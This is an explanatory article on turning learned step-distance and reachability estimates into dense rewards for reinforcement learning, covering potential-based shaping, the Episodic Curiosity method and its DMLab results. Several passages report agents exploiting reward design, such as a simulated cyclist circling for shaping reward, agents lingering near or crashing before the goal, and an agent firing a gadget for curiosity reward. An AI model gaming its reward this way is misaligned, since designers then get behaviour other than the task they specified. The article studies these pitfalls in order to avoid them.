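# Learned Distance-to-Goal and Reachability Estimates as Dense Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

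## Sparse rewards, distances in steps, and the ways to turn a distance into a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The task's designer supplies a rule that assigns a numerical reward to each step. For many tasks the easiest rule to write is a sparse reward, which is zero at almost every step and positive only when the task succeeds, such as when a robot has shut a drawer or a game character has found the exit. An agent that never succeeds by accident sees only zeros and has nothing to learn from.

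One remedy for sparse rewards is to estimate how far the agent is from its goal. A neural network takes two states and estimates how many time steps separate them, or whether the agent could get from one to the other within a few steps. The designer then converts this estimate into a dense reward, which varies from step to step and so gives the agent feedback before it has ever succeeded.

Learning distances in steps is older than deep learning. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced DG-learning, an algorithm for agents whose goal keeps changing. It estimates the number of steps to every possible goal, so what the agent learns on the way to one goal helps with the next. In a moderately large artificial environment with some randomness, it did better than Q-learning, the standard method of the time. A companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, describes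 tasks in which one goal situation yields a positive reward, every other situation yields zero, and the agent should reach the goal as soon as possible.

### Why a sparse reward gives no signal before the first success

At each time step the agent finds itself in a state s, a description of everything about the situation that bears on what can happen next. It takes an action a, lands in a new state s′ and receives a reward r. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, possibly with some randomness. An episode is one attempt at the task, and it ends when the agent enters a terminal state (the goal, say, or a crash) or when time runs out. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards after shrinking each one by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

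r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.95, a reward received ten steps later counts for about 60% as much as an immediate one. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected return.

Q-learning can fail to learn anything when every reward is zero. The algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves that estimate by a fraction of the error r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state s′. If all the estimates start at zero and every reward so far has been zero, the error is also zero, so the update changes nothing. Methods that adjust the policy directly have the same problem, because they make an action more likely when its return was better than usual, and every return so far has been the same.

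The chance of reaching the goal by luck falls quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose a task requires twenty correct two-way choices in a row and any mistake sends the agent back to the start. An agent choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. A reward of −1 for every step outside the goal doesn't help much either. Hartikainen, Haarnoja and colleagues (2019) point out in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that this reward provides no gradient towards the solution until the agent has reached the goal once.

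Four algorithms recur in the experiments on this problem. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) improves the policy using freshly collected episodes and limits how much a single update can change it. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also learns from stored older experience, and it adds a small reward for varied actions. Hindsight relabelling, usually called HER (for "hindsight experience replay"), learns from failures. *D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) explains that HER takes a step from an episode that missed its goal, replaces the goal with a state the agent reached later in that episode, recomputes the reward for the new goal, and adds the result to the stored experience. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) rewards the agent for reaching surprising states. A network predicts the next state, and the prediction error is the reward.

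### Three meanings of "distance in steps"

A goal on the far side of a wall may be one metre away but take forty steps to reach. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) distinguish spatial distance, which measures how similar two states are, from temporal distance, which concerns the time it takes to get from one to the other. When chance affects how long this takes, temporal distance becomes ambiguous, and researchers have defined it in different ways.

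Under the shortest-path reading, the distance from a state s to the goal g is the fewest actions that could lead from one to the other. Steccanella and Jonsson, in *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call this the minimum action distance and define it with two minimums, one over all policies and one over everything that could happen under each policy. A route that works one time in a thousand therefore counts as much as one that always works. Conveniently, any recording of the agent going from s to g gives an upper bound on this distance, whichever policy produced it. If the agent is in s and reaches g seven steps later, the distance is at most seven. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) estimates the same distance with a quasimetric, under which a detour is never shorter than the direct way but the way back can be longer than the way there.

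Hartikainen and colleagues instead define distance as the expected number of steps a particular policy takes to get from s to g, given that it visits both in the same episode. An inefficient policy therefore makes states look far apart. The average excludes attempts that never reach g, so a risky path can look as short as a safe one.

*Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) bases its distance on the discounted probability of arriving. This is the average of γᴴ, where H is the random number of steps until the agent first reaches the goal, and is infinite if it never does. The average is close to 1 when arrival is quick and certain, and each failure contributes zero to it. The distance is minus the logarithm of this average, under the policy that makes the distance smallest. The paper writes the distance using a ratio of two discounted probabilities of being at the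 goal, one for an agent that starts there and one for an agent that starts at s. The ratio cancels the time the agent spends at the goal after arriving. Dividing the distance by −log γ converts it into an equivalent number of certain steps.

These definitions of distance give different values when, for example, the agent reaches the goal from some state in exactly 2 steps half the time and otherwise never reaches it. The shortest path is 2 steps, and so is the average over the attempts that succeed. With γ = 0.9, the discounted probability is 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405. Since log 0.405 / log 0.9 ≈ 8.6, the state is as far from the goal by this measure as one from which the agent is sure to arrive in about 8.6 steps.

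If the failures are instead slow successes, so that the agent takes 2 steps half the time and 10 steps otherwise, the shortest path is still 2, but the average rises to 6. The discounted version falls to about 5.2, which is below the average because discounting gives quick arrivals more weight. All three numbers are equal when the environment has no randomness and the agent follows the best policy. Much of the difference among the methods therefore comes from randomness, such as slippery floors or unreliable grippers, and from half-trained policies.

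### Four ways to turn a distance into a reward

It helps to convert the distance into a score Φ(s) that increases as the state s gets closer to the goal. Φ(s) can be the negative of the distance, or a goal proximity between 0 and 1, such as 0.9 raised to the number of steps left.

The simplest conversion is the absolute reward, which pays the agent the score of the state it has just entered, Φ(s′). Hartikainen and colleagues do this with minus their learned distance. A difference reward pays the change in score instead, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so that standing still earns nothing and going backwards costs as much as the same stretch earned going forwards. Potential-based shaping looks almost identical. It keeps the task's own reward and adds

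F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to it at every step. Steccanella and Jonsson use their learned distance in this way, with Φ equal to minus the estimated number of actions to the goal.

A novelty bonus does not use the goal. The network compares the current state with states the agent has already visited, often those stored in an episodic memory that is cleared when the episode ends. The agent receives extra reward when the current state is many steps from all of them. This suits tasks where the goal's location is unknown, but it encourages the agent to seek unfamiliar states and leads to success only incidentally.

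Any added reward can change what the agent learns to do. In the standard example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), illustrates the problem with numbers. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. Moving forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting, an agent that keeps repeating the two moves eventually collects more reward than it could by reaching the goal.

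### The policy-invariance theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Take any function Φ of the state, however badly chosen, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every transition. The new task has exactly the same optimal policies as the old one. They also proved a converse: an added reward of any other form can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment, so a designer who knows nothing further about the environment has no other safe choice. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is harmless too, as in ordinary utility theory.)

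The reason is a sum that collapses. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) on entering s₁ and loses the same amount on leaving it, and the terms for s₂ cancel in the same way. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and the scores are bounded, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches zero and shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so this change is the same for every policy and their ranking stays the same. According to Klassen's slides, this holds for all policies, not only the best, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is also nearly optimal for the original.

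*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single moves around a loop can earn positive shaping reward, even though the agent cannot raise its discounted total by going round. This corrects a common overstatement, that the theorem makes every step of every loop worthless.

When episodes end, shaping can change which choice is best, because the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) depends on where the agent finishes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample in which a state with a score of 0 has two exits. The first exit has a task reward of 0 and a score of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a score of 10. With shaping, the first exit returns 1,000γ and the second returns 100 + 10γ, so the agent wrongly prefers the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, as it always does in practice.

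The fix is to set the score to zero in the state where the episode ends. An agent that has moved through higher and higher scores then loses the whole accumulated amount at the last step. The rule also applies to episodes cut off by a time limit, because the agent's position at that moment still depends on its actions. The same state can keep its ordinary score in episodes that pass through it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) states the same requirement, including for truncated episodes.

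The original theorem also assumes a fixed score, but a learned score changes while the network that produces it is training. The shaping terms still cancel if the score added when the agent enters a state equals the score subtracted when it leaves. Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee to scores that change in this way in 2012. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on their result to keep improving its score throughout training. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) cautions that the extension covers only this structure, not every time-varying bonus. The theorem as Ng and colleagues stated it does not cover a novelty bonus computed from episodic memory, because that bonus depends on what the agent has already seen and not on the state alone.

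### A corridor with a goal at the end

A corridor example shows how the conversions differ. Each cell scores 0.9ᵈ, where d is the number of steps left to the goal, so the goal scores 1, the cell before it 0.9, and the cell before that 0.81. The discount factor is 0.95, and for now there is no task reward. An agent in the last cell before the goal can either wait there forever or step into the goal and end the episode.

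| Reward at each step | Waiting for ever | Entering the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, Φ(s′) | 0.9 / (1 − 0.95) = 18 | 1 |
| Difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| Potential-based, goal scored as zero | (0.95 × 0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.95) = −0.9 | 0.95 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 |

Under the absolute reward, the agent does best by standing outside the door. A task reward of 1 for entering would not change this, because it would have to exceed 17. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes the general pattern, in which bonuses that repeat at every step can favour long episodes.

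Using minus the distance as the absolute reward reverses the problem. Waiting one step from the goal now earns −1 per step, or −20 in total, while entering the goal earns 0, so the agent enters. But every other way of ending the episode also becomes attractive. An agent ten steps out that walks straight to the goal receives a discounted total of about −39.5, but it would receive only −10 if it could end the episode immediately by crashing where it stands.

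Both totals in the potential-based row are −0.9, as the theorem requires. Shaping alone gives the agent no reason to prefer entering to waiting, and Müller and Kudenko state explicitly that the incentive to finish at the goal has to come from the task reward. With a task reward of 1 for entering, the totals become 0.1 for entering and −0.9 for waiting, the same gap of 1 as without shaping. If a designer leaves the goal's score at 1, entering gets 0.95 − 0.9 = 0.05, so the agent is encouraged to enter, but the theorem's guarantee no longer holds. A leftover score of this kind caused the failure in Grześ's example with two exits.

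The difference reward seems to have the best row in the table, and it is popular for that reason. Its sum does not collapse completely, however. Over three steps,

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ²Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂)],

and over n steps the total is γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) plus (1 − γ) times the discounted scores of all the states in between. The last part is a small payment for spending time in high-scoring places. An agent two steps from the goal that moves forward and back again earns 0.09 − 0.95 × 0.09 = 0.0045 per round trip, where an undiscounted sum would give exactly zero.

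For episodes that never end, the identity makes the difference total equal to (1 − γ) times the absolute total, minus the constant Φ(s₀), so the two rewards rank all behaviour in the same order. The rankings can differ only when episodes end. Under the difference reward, entering the goal is worth as much as collecting the goal's score of 1 forever (0.05 × 20 − 0.9 = 0.1), whereas the absolute reward gives that score only once.

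In the corridor, the incentive to linger does no harm, because from two steps out, going back and forth forever earns about 0.046 and walking in earns 0.185. The incentive can change the agent's decision when the last step is risky. Suppose trying to enter succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends the episode in a failure state with a score of 0. Under the difference reward alone, trying is worth p − 0.9 and waiting is worth 0, so the agent tries only if p exceeds 0.9. Adding a task reward of 1 for success lowers that threshold to 0.45. If potential-based shaping replaces the difference reward and the task reward stays the same, trying is worth p − 0.9 and waiting is worth −0.9, so the agent tries whenever p is above 0, as it would without shaping.

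### Learning speed

The theorem covers which policy is best but not how long the agent takes to find it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) takes its title from this gap. Ng and colleagues noted that the ideal score is the optimal value function, the best return obtainable from each state. With that score, the reward is exactly zero for every optimal action and negative for every mistake, so the agent hardly needs to look ahead.

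Even then, the agent can fail to learn. Müller and Kudenko gave a Q-learning agent this perfect score on a 25 by 25 grid and varied only the starting value of its estimates. Starting from 0, it converged fast, though its performance took many more steps to settle. Starting from 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 training steps. When the estimates start too high, the agent has to try every action, perhaps several times, before the good one stands out. When they start too low, a bad action it happened to try early looks better than any untried one, so the agent keeps repeating it. Müller and Kudenko propose adding a suitable constant to the score of every non-terminal state, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged and brings the rewards into line with the starting estimates. This works less well when episodes are short or when it matters a great deal which terminal state the agent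 reaches, because the terminal score has to stay at zero.

They also stress that, with any smoothly varying positive score, a step towards the goal earns a negative shaping reward if it improves the score by less than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. For a proximity of the form βᵈ, steps towards the goal earn positive shaping reward only if β is smaller than γ. The corridor example meets this condition, with β = 0.9 and γ = 0.95. With a proximity of 0.97ᵈ and the same discount, every correct step would earn a small negative reward. Standing still would earn a more negative one, so correct steps still rank higher, but the signal is much harder to learn from early in training.

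Evidence from larger systems is mixed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary and potential-based reward shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based kind sped up learning only marginally. However, the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to their weights. This is a smaller benefit than one might expect from the theorem, but it helps when a designer has to balance many reward terms by hand.

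The choice of distance measure probably matters as much as the formula that turns it into a reward. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* cites experiments by Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), who trained PPO agents in mazes and found that a reward based on the shortest path worked better than one based on simple distance. It also cites 2023 work in MiniGrid, a family of simple grid mazes, where a learned representation that took obstacles into account gave better shaping than one that did not. The designer of a simulated maze can get the shortest path from the map, but a robot that sees through a camera has no such map, so a network has to learn the number of steps from experience.

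## A reachability classifier as a novelty bonus: Episodic Curiosity, 2018

In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to judge whether two camera views are within a few steps of each other, and used it to reward exploration. The classifier learns from recordings of the agent's own wandering and needs no map. The agent sees only images and does not know where the goal is. At each step it earns a bonus if its current view seems to be more than a few steps from the views it has stored since the episode began. The method adds this bonus to the task reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO in all the paper's experiments) learns from the sum.

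### Training the reachability network

Savinov and colleagues make labelled pairs from the images in the agent's episodes. They choose a number of steps k and a multiplier m. A pair is a positive example if its two images are at most k steps apart in the same episode, and a negative example if they are more than m × k steps apart. They don't use pairs in between.

With k = 5 and m = 5, for example, images 100 and 103 form a positive pair, images 100 and 140 form a negative pair, and images 100 and 115 are not used as a pair. Without this gap, the classifier would have to distinguish five steps from six, which is impossible from two images alone. The labelling procedure comes from earlier work on topological memory, in which a similar classifier helps an agent find its way to a known goal.

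The reachability network has two parts. An embedding network E compresses each image into a list of 512 numbers. A comparator network C takes two such lists and outputs a number between 0 and 1, so the whole classifier is

R(oᵢ, oⱼ) = C(E(oᵢ), E(oⱼ)).

This split saves work later, because the agent can embed each image once and keep only the 512 numbers.

Training minimises the logistic loss, which is −log R for a positive pair and −log(1 − R) for a negative one. An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 if the pair is positive and 2.30 if it is negative, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The average loss is lowest when the classifier outputs, for each kind of pair, the fraction of such pairs that are positive. A score of 0.8 therefore means that about four in five similar training pairs were at most k steps apart. On held-out pairs, the classifier was right about 93% of the time.

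Savinov and colleagues tried two sources of training data for the classifier. In the offline version, the classifier learns from images collected by an agent taking random actions before the main training starts. In the online version, the images come from the agent's current policy, and the classifier is trained again every 720,000 steps as that policy changes.

### Computing the bonus

The episodic memory holds up to 200 embeddings. At every step the agent embeds its current view, and the comparator scores it against each stored embedding. The method then reduces these scores to a single similarity S, between 0 and 1, and pays

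b = α(β − S).

The constant α scales the bonus relative to the task reward, and β is the similarity at which the bonus changes sign. If b exceeds a novelty threshold, the agent adds the current embedding to the memory. Once the memory is full, each new embedding replaces a random old one.

Suppose the memory holds eleven views and the comparator gives these scores, sorted from low to high: 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.97. The similarity is the 90th percentile, which for eleven numbers is the tenth, 0.20. In DMLab, a simulator of three-dimensional mazes, the settings were α = 0.03, β = 0.5 and a threshold of 0. The bonus is 0.03 × (0.5 − 0.20) = 0.009, which is above the threshold, so the agent stores the current view. If the two highest scores had been 0.90 and 0.97, the similarity would have been 0.90 and the bonus −0.012, and the agent would not have stored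 it.

In theory the maximum would be the right choice, because a single nearby memory is enough to make a place familiar. In the example it would have given S = 0.97 and a bonus of −0.014. But the maximum is sensitive to the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier gave wrongly high scores to 1% of comparisons with distant views, and these mistakes were independent, a new place compared with 200 remembered views would get at least one such score 87% of the time, and so would usually look familiar.

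The percentile also has a drawback. With a full memory, about 20 stored views must score high before the bonus disappears, so an agent can keep receiving it for a while in a place it has already seen. Each bonus adds another view of that place to the memory, so the bonus eventually stops.

The agent also needs a threshold for storing views. Without one, the memory would always contain the view from the previous step. The current view is one step away from it, so nothing would ever count as new if the bonus used the maximum similarity. Using a percentile makes this less certain, but the memory would still fill with near-duplicates. With a threshold of 0 and β = 0.5, the agent stores a view only when its similarity is below 0.5, so the memory becomes a sparse record of where the agent has been.

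### A reward for distance from the past

This bonus rewards distance, unlike a goal-based score. The similarity enters with a minus sign, so the agent receives more reward the less its view resembles anything in memory. The bonus for a view also shrinks once the agent has stored a few views like it. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, show this effect on an agent that runs in circles. After the first lap, every view matches something in memory, and the bonus drops to zero or below.

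The memory in Episodic Curiosity contains no actions or returns and influences behaviour only through the bonus. This is unusual, as most of the methods in Ramani's *A Short Survey on Memory Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) store which actions led to high returns so that the agent can repeat them.

The choice of β determines whether the bonus favours long or short episodes, as the sign of the absolute reward did in the corridor example. With β = 1 the bonus is never negative, so the agent gains by staying alive. With β = 0.5 the bonus is negative for familiar views, so an agent that has run out of new places would do better to end the episode if it could. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to get a high score in some Atari games, such as Breakout. Savinov and colleagues found that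 0.5 works well when episodes have a fixed length, and they prefer 1 when the length can vary.

Episodic Curiosity used β = 1 for a simulated four-legged "ant", whose episode ends early if its body rises too high or sinks too low. The ant might therefore have learned only to stay upright, so the experimenters also trained one with a constant reward of 1 per step. That ant survived longer than an untrained one but hardly moved. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each successive circle the ant crosses as it moves outwards, the ant trained with the constant reward scored 0.45, plain PPO scored 0.59 and the ant with the novelty bonus scored 6.53, though its scores varied widely between runs (standard deviation 3.57). The bonus was computed from the images of a camera on the ant's body, and the experimenters covered the floor with random textures to give those images visible detail.

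### The noisy-television problem

The main alternative to Episodic Curiosity in 2018 was ICM, which rewards the agent for prediction errors. A thought experiment illustrates the weakness of this reward. An agent is searching for a goal in a maze that also contains a television, and it holds the remote control. Each press switches to a random channel. The agent can't learn to predict the next picture, so each press produces a large error and therefore a large reward, and the agent has little reason to leave.

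Burda and colleagues point out more generally that even a perfect model of a random environment has an expected error equal to the entropy of the next state, a measure of how unpredictable that state is. An agent that seeks prediction errors therefore goes where the entropy is highest. Errors can also persist in an environment with no randomness if the model is too small or the agent sees too little of its surroundings.

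*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the idea of rewarding prediction error and this difficulty with it to papers by Jürgen Schmidhuber from 1991. ICM partly avoids the difficulty by predicting features trained to reveal which action the agent took, which tend to omit anything the agent cannot affect. This helps with a television that changes by itself, but not with one the agent can change by remote control.

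Burda and colleagues put the television in a nine-room maze with a reward only at the goal. PPO without curiosity never found the goal. With a prediction-error bonus and no television, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. Adding the television slowed learning drastically, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. Savinov and colleagues overstate this result when they write that the agent learns to switch channels forever.

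Step distance can avoid this problem because the views before and after a channel change are one step apart. Such pairs are positive examples in the training data, so the classifier learns to ignore what is on the screen. Savinov and Lillicrap also argue that after enough presses, every channel is in the episodic memory, so showing the channels in random order produces nothing new. Their argument holds only if the number of channels is limited, whereas the one based on training labels would also apply to a screen of pure noise.

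DMLab's standard set of nine actions includes firing a gadget that makes bright marks on the walls. Firing is useless for finding a goal, but it can distract a curious agent much as a television does. On the harder mazes, the ICM agent learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. The marks follow fixed rules, so they are predictable in principle, but they were too complicated for ICM's model. The Episodic Curiosity agent did not develop this habit, since the view after firing is still only one step from the view before it.

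### Results in DMLab and VizDoom

Savinov and colleagues first used VizDoom, a simulator based on the game Doom, to check that their implementation of ICM worked. The agent has one minute to find a goal in a fixed maze, starting from a random place, a room at medium distance from the goal or a very distant room. ICM and Episodic Curiosity both reached 100% success from all three. Episodic Curiosity reached this at least twice as fast, even counting the steps that trained its classifier. The evidence is modest because each method had only three runs and the experimenters tuned their settings on the same maze.

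The DMLab experiments are harder. The maze's layout and wall textures change with every episode, and the final scores come from hundreds of mazes that the agent never saw in training. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to a random new place, from which it can return to the goal for another 10. An episode lasts two minutes of game time, or 1,800 steps, with the chosen action repeated four times in each step. At that rate, k = 5 steps is a third of a second. The bonus cannot exceed 0.015 per step, so even if every step were novel, the bonuses for an episode would add up to at most 27, less than the reward for three visits to the goal.

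Every method was trained for 20 million steps, each repeating one action four times, in each of 30 runs with different random seeds. For the offline classifier, this total included the 2.5 million random steps used to train it. For comparison, a "grid oracle" used the agent's true coordinates, which the other methods lack, to give a bonus for each new cell of the floor the agent visited. The table gives the average scores.

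| Task | PPO | PPO + ICM | Offline classifier | Online classifier | Grid oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 27.0 | 23.8 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 56.7 |
| Very Sparse | 8.6 | 11.2 | 24.7 | 40.5 | 54.3 |
| Sparse + Doors | 1.5 | 2.7 | 8.5 | 19.8 | 29.4 |
| No Reward (area covered) | 191 | 72 | 475 | 472 | 796 |
| No Reward, firing disabled (area covered) | 217 | 87 | 492 | 457 | 795 |
| Dense 1 | 22.8 | 20.9 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 20.9 |
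| Dense 2 | 9.41 | 9.39 | 9.53 | 9.60 | 8.97 |

In the "Sparse" task, the agent and the goal sometimes start in the same room, so even plain PPO reaches the goal almost three times per episode, and the offline classifier adds nothing. "Very Sparse" keeps their starting positions apart. Plain PPO then averages less than one visit per episode, while the agent averages about two and a half with the offline classifier and four with the online one. In the task with doors, which make the routes longer still, plain PPO reaches the goal about once in seven episodes, while the agent with the online classifier reaches it twice per episode.

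The online version outperforms the offline one by a large margin in all three goal-reaching tasks but has no lead when there is no task reward. This may be because an agent that has started to find goals moves more purposefully than a random one, which gives the classifier better examples of what a few steps can achieve. The experiments do not test this explanation.

The "No Reward" task removes the goal and measures how much of the maze the agent covers. Every sparse-reward task is like this until the agent first succeeds. Both versions of Episodic Curiosity covered more than twice as much as plain PPO, which in effect acts at random when there is no reward. ICM covered less than half as much as PPO. Its coverage rose early in training, then fell as the agent learned to fire its gadget, and disabling the gadget barely helped. Savinov and colleagues suspect from the videos that the agent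 stayed close to richly textured walls, where a small movement changes the view most. On a sparse-reward task, an agent trained with ICM would have to reach its first goal before its coverage falls.

A good bonus should also not hurt performance on tasks that already provide frequent rewards. In "Dense 1" the agent earns rewards for collecting keys and opening doors, and in "Dense 2" it picks up good objects and avoids bad ones. The online version matched or slightly beat PPO in both. The offline version scored 13% lower than PPO in "Dense 1", 19.9 against 22.8. Savinov and colleagues do not regard this difference as significant, although it is about four times the larger of the two standard deviations they report. The grid oracle did worst in "Dense 2", where it sometimes ran around to cover ground and failed to collect all the good objects.

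The results depend little on k or the memory size. Offline scores in "Very Sparse" stayed between 20.8 and 31.1 as k varied from 2 to 10, with no clear trend, and between 19.4 and 24.7 for memories of 100 to 500 views. The comparator matters far more. Replacing it with a simple product of the two embeddings cut the classifier's accuracy from 93% to 78% and the agent's score to 5.8, below plain PPO. Giving each of the two images its own embedding network restored the accuracy even with the simple product. The full method ran 1.84 times slower than plain PPO, while ICM ran only 1.09 times slower.

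### A television in the corner of the screen

To test the noisy-television argument, Savinov and colleagues filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view with random images. In some versions, an extra action switched the image to one from a set of 3, 10 or 30 animal pictures. In others, the screen showed noise that changed either at every step or only when the agent took that action. These are the average scores in "Very Sparse".

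| Method | No television | 3 pictures | 10 pictures | 30 pictures | Noise at every step | Noise on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 8.6 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| PPO + ICM | 11.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Offline classifier | 24.7 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 7.4 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Online classifier | 40.5 | 20.5 | 17.8 | 16.8 | 26.0 | 12.5 |
| Grid oracle | 54.3 | 35.4 | 35.9 | 36.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 |

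Episodic Curiosity outscored PPO and ICM in every version, but its scores still fell sharply. The offline classifier lost 70% with 30 pictures and ended up barely above plain PPO, and the online classifier lost 69% when the agent could call up noise on demand. Some of the loss evidently came from random pictures making the maze harder to navigate. The oracle's score also fell by about a third, even though its bonus depends only on position and gives the agent no reason to watch the television.

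The offline version did worse with more pictures, as expected if the screen stops producing a bonus only after most of them are in memory. But noise that never repeats hurt it less than a set of 30 pictures did, probably because noise always looks much the same and is easier for the classifier to disregard than photographs that differ from one another. Using step distance therefore reduces the agent's attraction to the television but does not eliminate it.

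Researchers still use the noisy-television problem to test exploration methods. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares methods in a grid world where half the cells show 200 new random bits on every visit, so training cannot remove the prediction error there. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) also learn from which states follow one another in time, but they use no episodic memory. They reward the agent for states and actions whose futures are hard to predict from the learned features. Fresh noise at each step does not help match a state with its future, so training does not favor features that encode it. In their test, the agent explored equally well with and without a noisy television.

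### What the labels measure

The classifier's labels are based on the number of steps the agent took between two observations, which is only an upper bound on the shortest path. The positive labels are therefore correct, but the negative ones can be wrong. For example, if an agent wanders around a pillar for forty steps and returns to its starting point, its first and last views are labelled as far apart even though they are almost identical.

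Random behaviour makes such mislabelling common. If an agent in a corridor steps left or right with equal chance, it is within 5 cells of its starting point 67% of the time after 26 steps, just past the threshold for a negative example when k = 5 and m = 5. Pairs separated by hundreds of steps are mislabelled less often, and an agent in a real maze does not move quite like this. Still, the classifier's score depends on both how far apart two places are and how directly the agent moved between them in the training data. When the online version retrains on a new policy, the same pair of views can get a different score even though the maze has not changed. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025), whose method learns a quasimetric instead, reports that Episodic Curiosity struggles to learn temporal distance accurately.

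The labels also don't depend on direction. Two views five steps apart form a positive pair whichever the agent saw first, so the top and bottom of a ledge count as equally close in both directions, even if the agent can jump down but not climb up. This matters little in a maze where the agent can always turn back.

A reachability classifier can do worse than no classifier when the agent meets states unlike its training data. Plain PPO scored 8.6 on the "Very Sparse" task, and Savinov and colleagues raised this to 19.3 with a classifier trained on all thirty levels of a standard DMLab collection. A classifier trained only on "Dense 2", which takes place in a single room with unchanging walls, reduced the score to 0.8. It also reduced coverage in the "No Reward" task to 43, compared with 191 for random behaviour. The bonus from this classifier was dense but had little to do with where the agent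 had been.

Another difficulty is that the policy in these experiments takes the current image as input and has no access to the episodic memory. The same view can earn a bonus early in an episode and a penalty later, and the policy cannot distinguish the two situations from its input. It can learn habits that usually lead to new places, but it cannot check which corridors it has already tried. Savinov and colleagues name this as the next problem to fix.

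## Pointing a reachability classifier at a goal or against detours

A reachability classifier can provide a goal-based reward by comparing the agent's current view with a picture of the goal instead of with the agent's episodic memory. The agent then gets more reward when the goal seems to be within k steps. This gives useful feedback near the goal but almost none farther away.

### Why the reward becomes sparse again

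Suppose that k = 5 and that the goal is at the end of a corridor, 40 steps from the start. A perfect classifier outputs 0 until the agent is five steps from the goal, and 1 from there on. A trained network's output changes more gradually, but the network isn't trained to score 30 steps higher than 40. With the margin used in Episodic Curiosity (m = 5), every pair more than 25 steps apart is a negative example with a target of 0. The training set contains no pairs between 5 and 25 steps apart, so no target constrains the output in that range.

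An agent that steps at random, with a wall behind its starting point, takes 1,600 steps on average to first reach the goal and 1,225 to get within five steps of it. The classifier therefore shortens the average wait for the first reward by less than a quarter.

A larger k only moves the boundary. With k = 40, the output is already near 1 at the start and stays there, so the agent gets as much reward for standing still as for walking. This flatness can be useful when the output isn't used as a reward. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) uses its scores to choose training examples, so it deliberately scores goals 2 and 10 steps away alike.

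### Chaining short-range judgments

A classifier that recognises only nearby places can still guide an agent to a distant one if the agent remembers enough places in between. *Semi-parametric Topological Memory for Navigation* (Savinov, Dosovitskiy and Koltun, 2018) describes a system that plans a route through these remembered places and uses no reward.

The classifier was trained on images from a randomly moving agent, with k = 20 and m = 5. In a new maze, the system receives a five-minute video of someone wandering around, with no record of their actions. Each stored image becomes a node in a graph. The system links consecutive images, as well as images from different parts of the video if the classifier gives them a high enough score.

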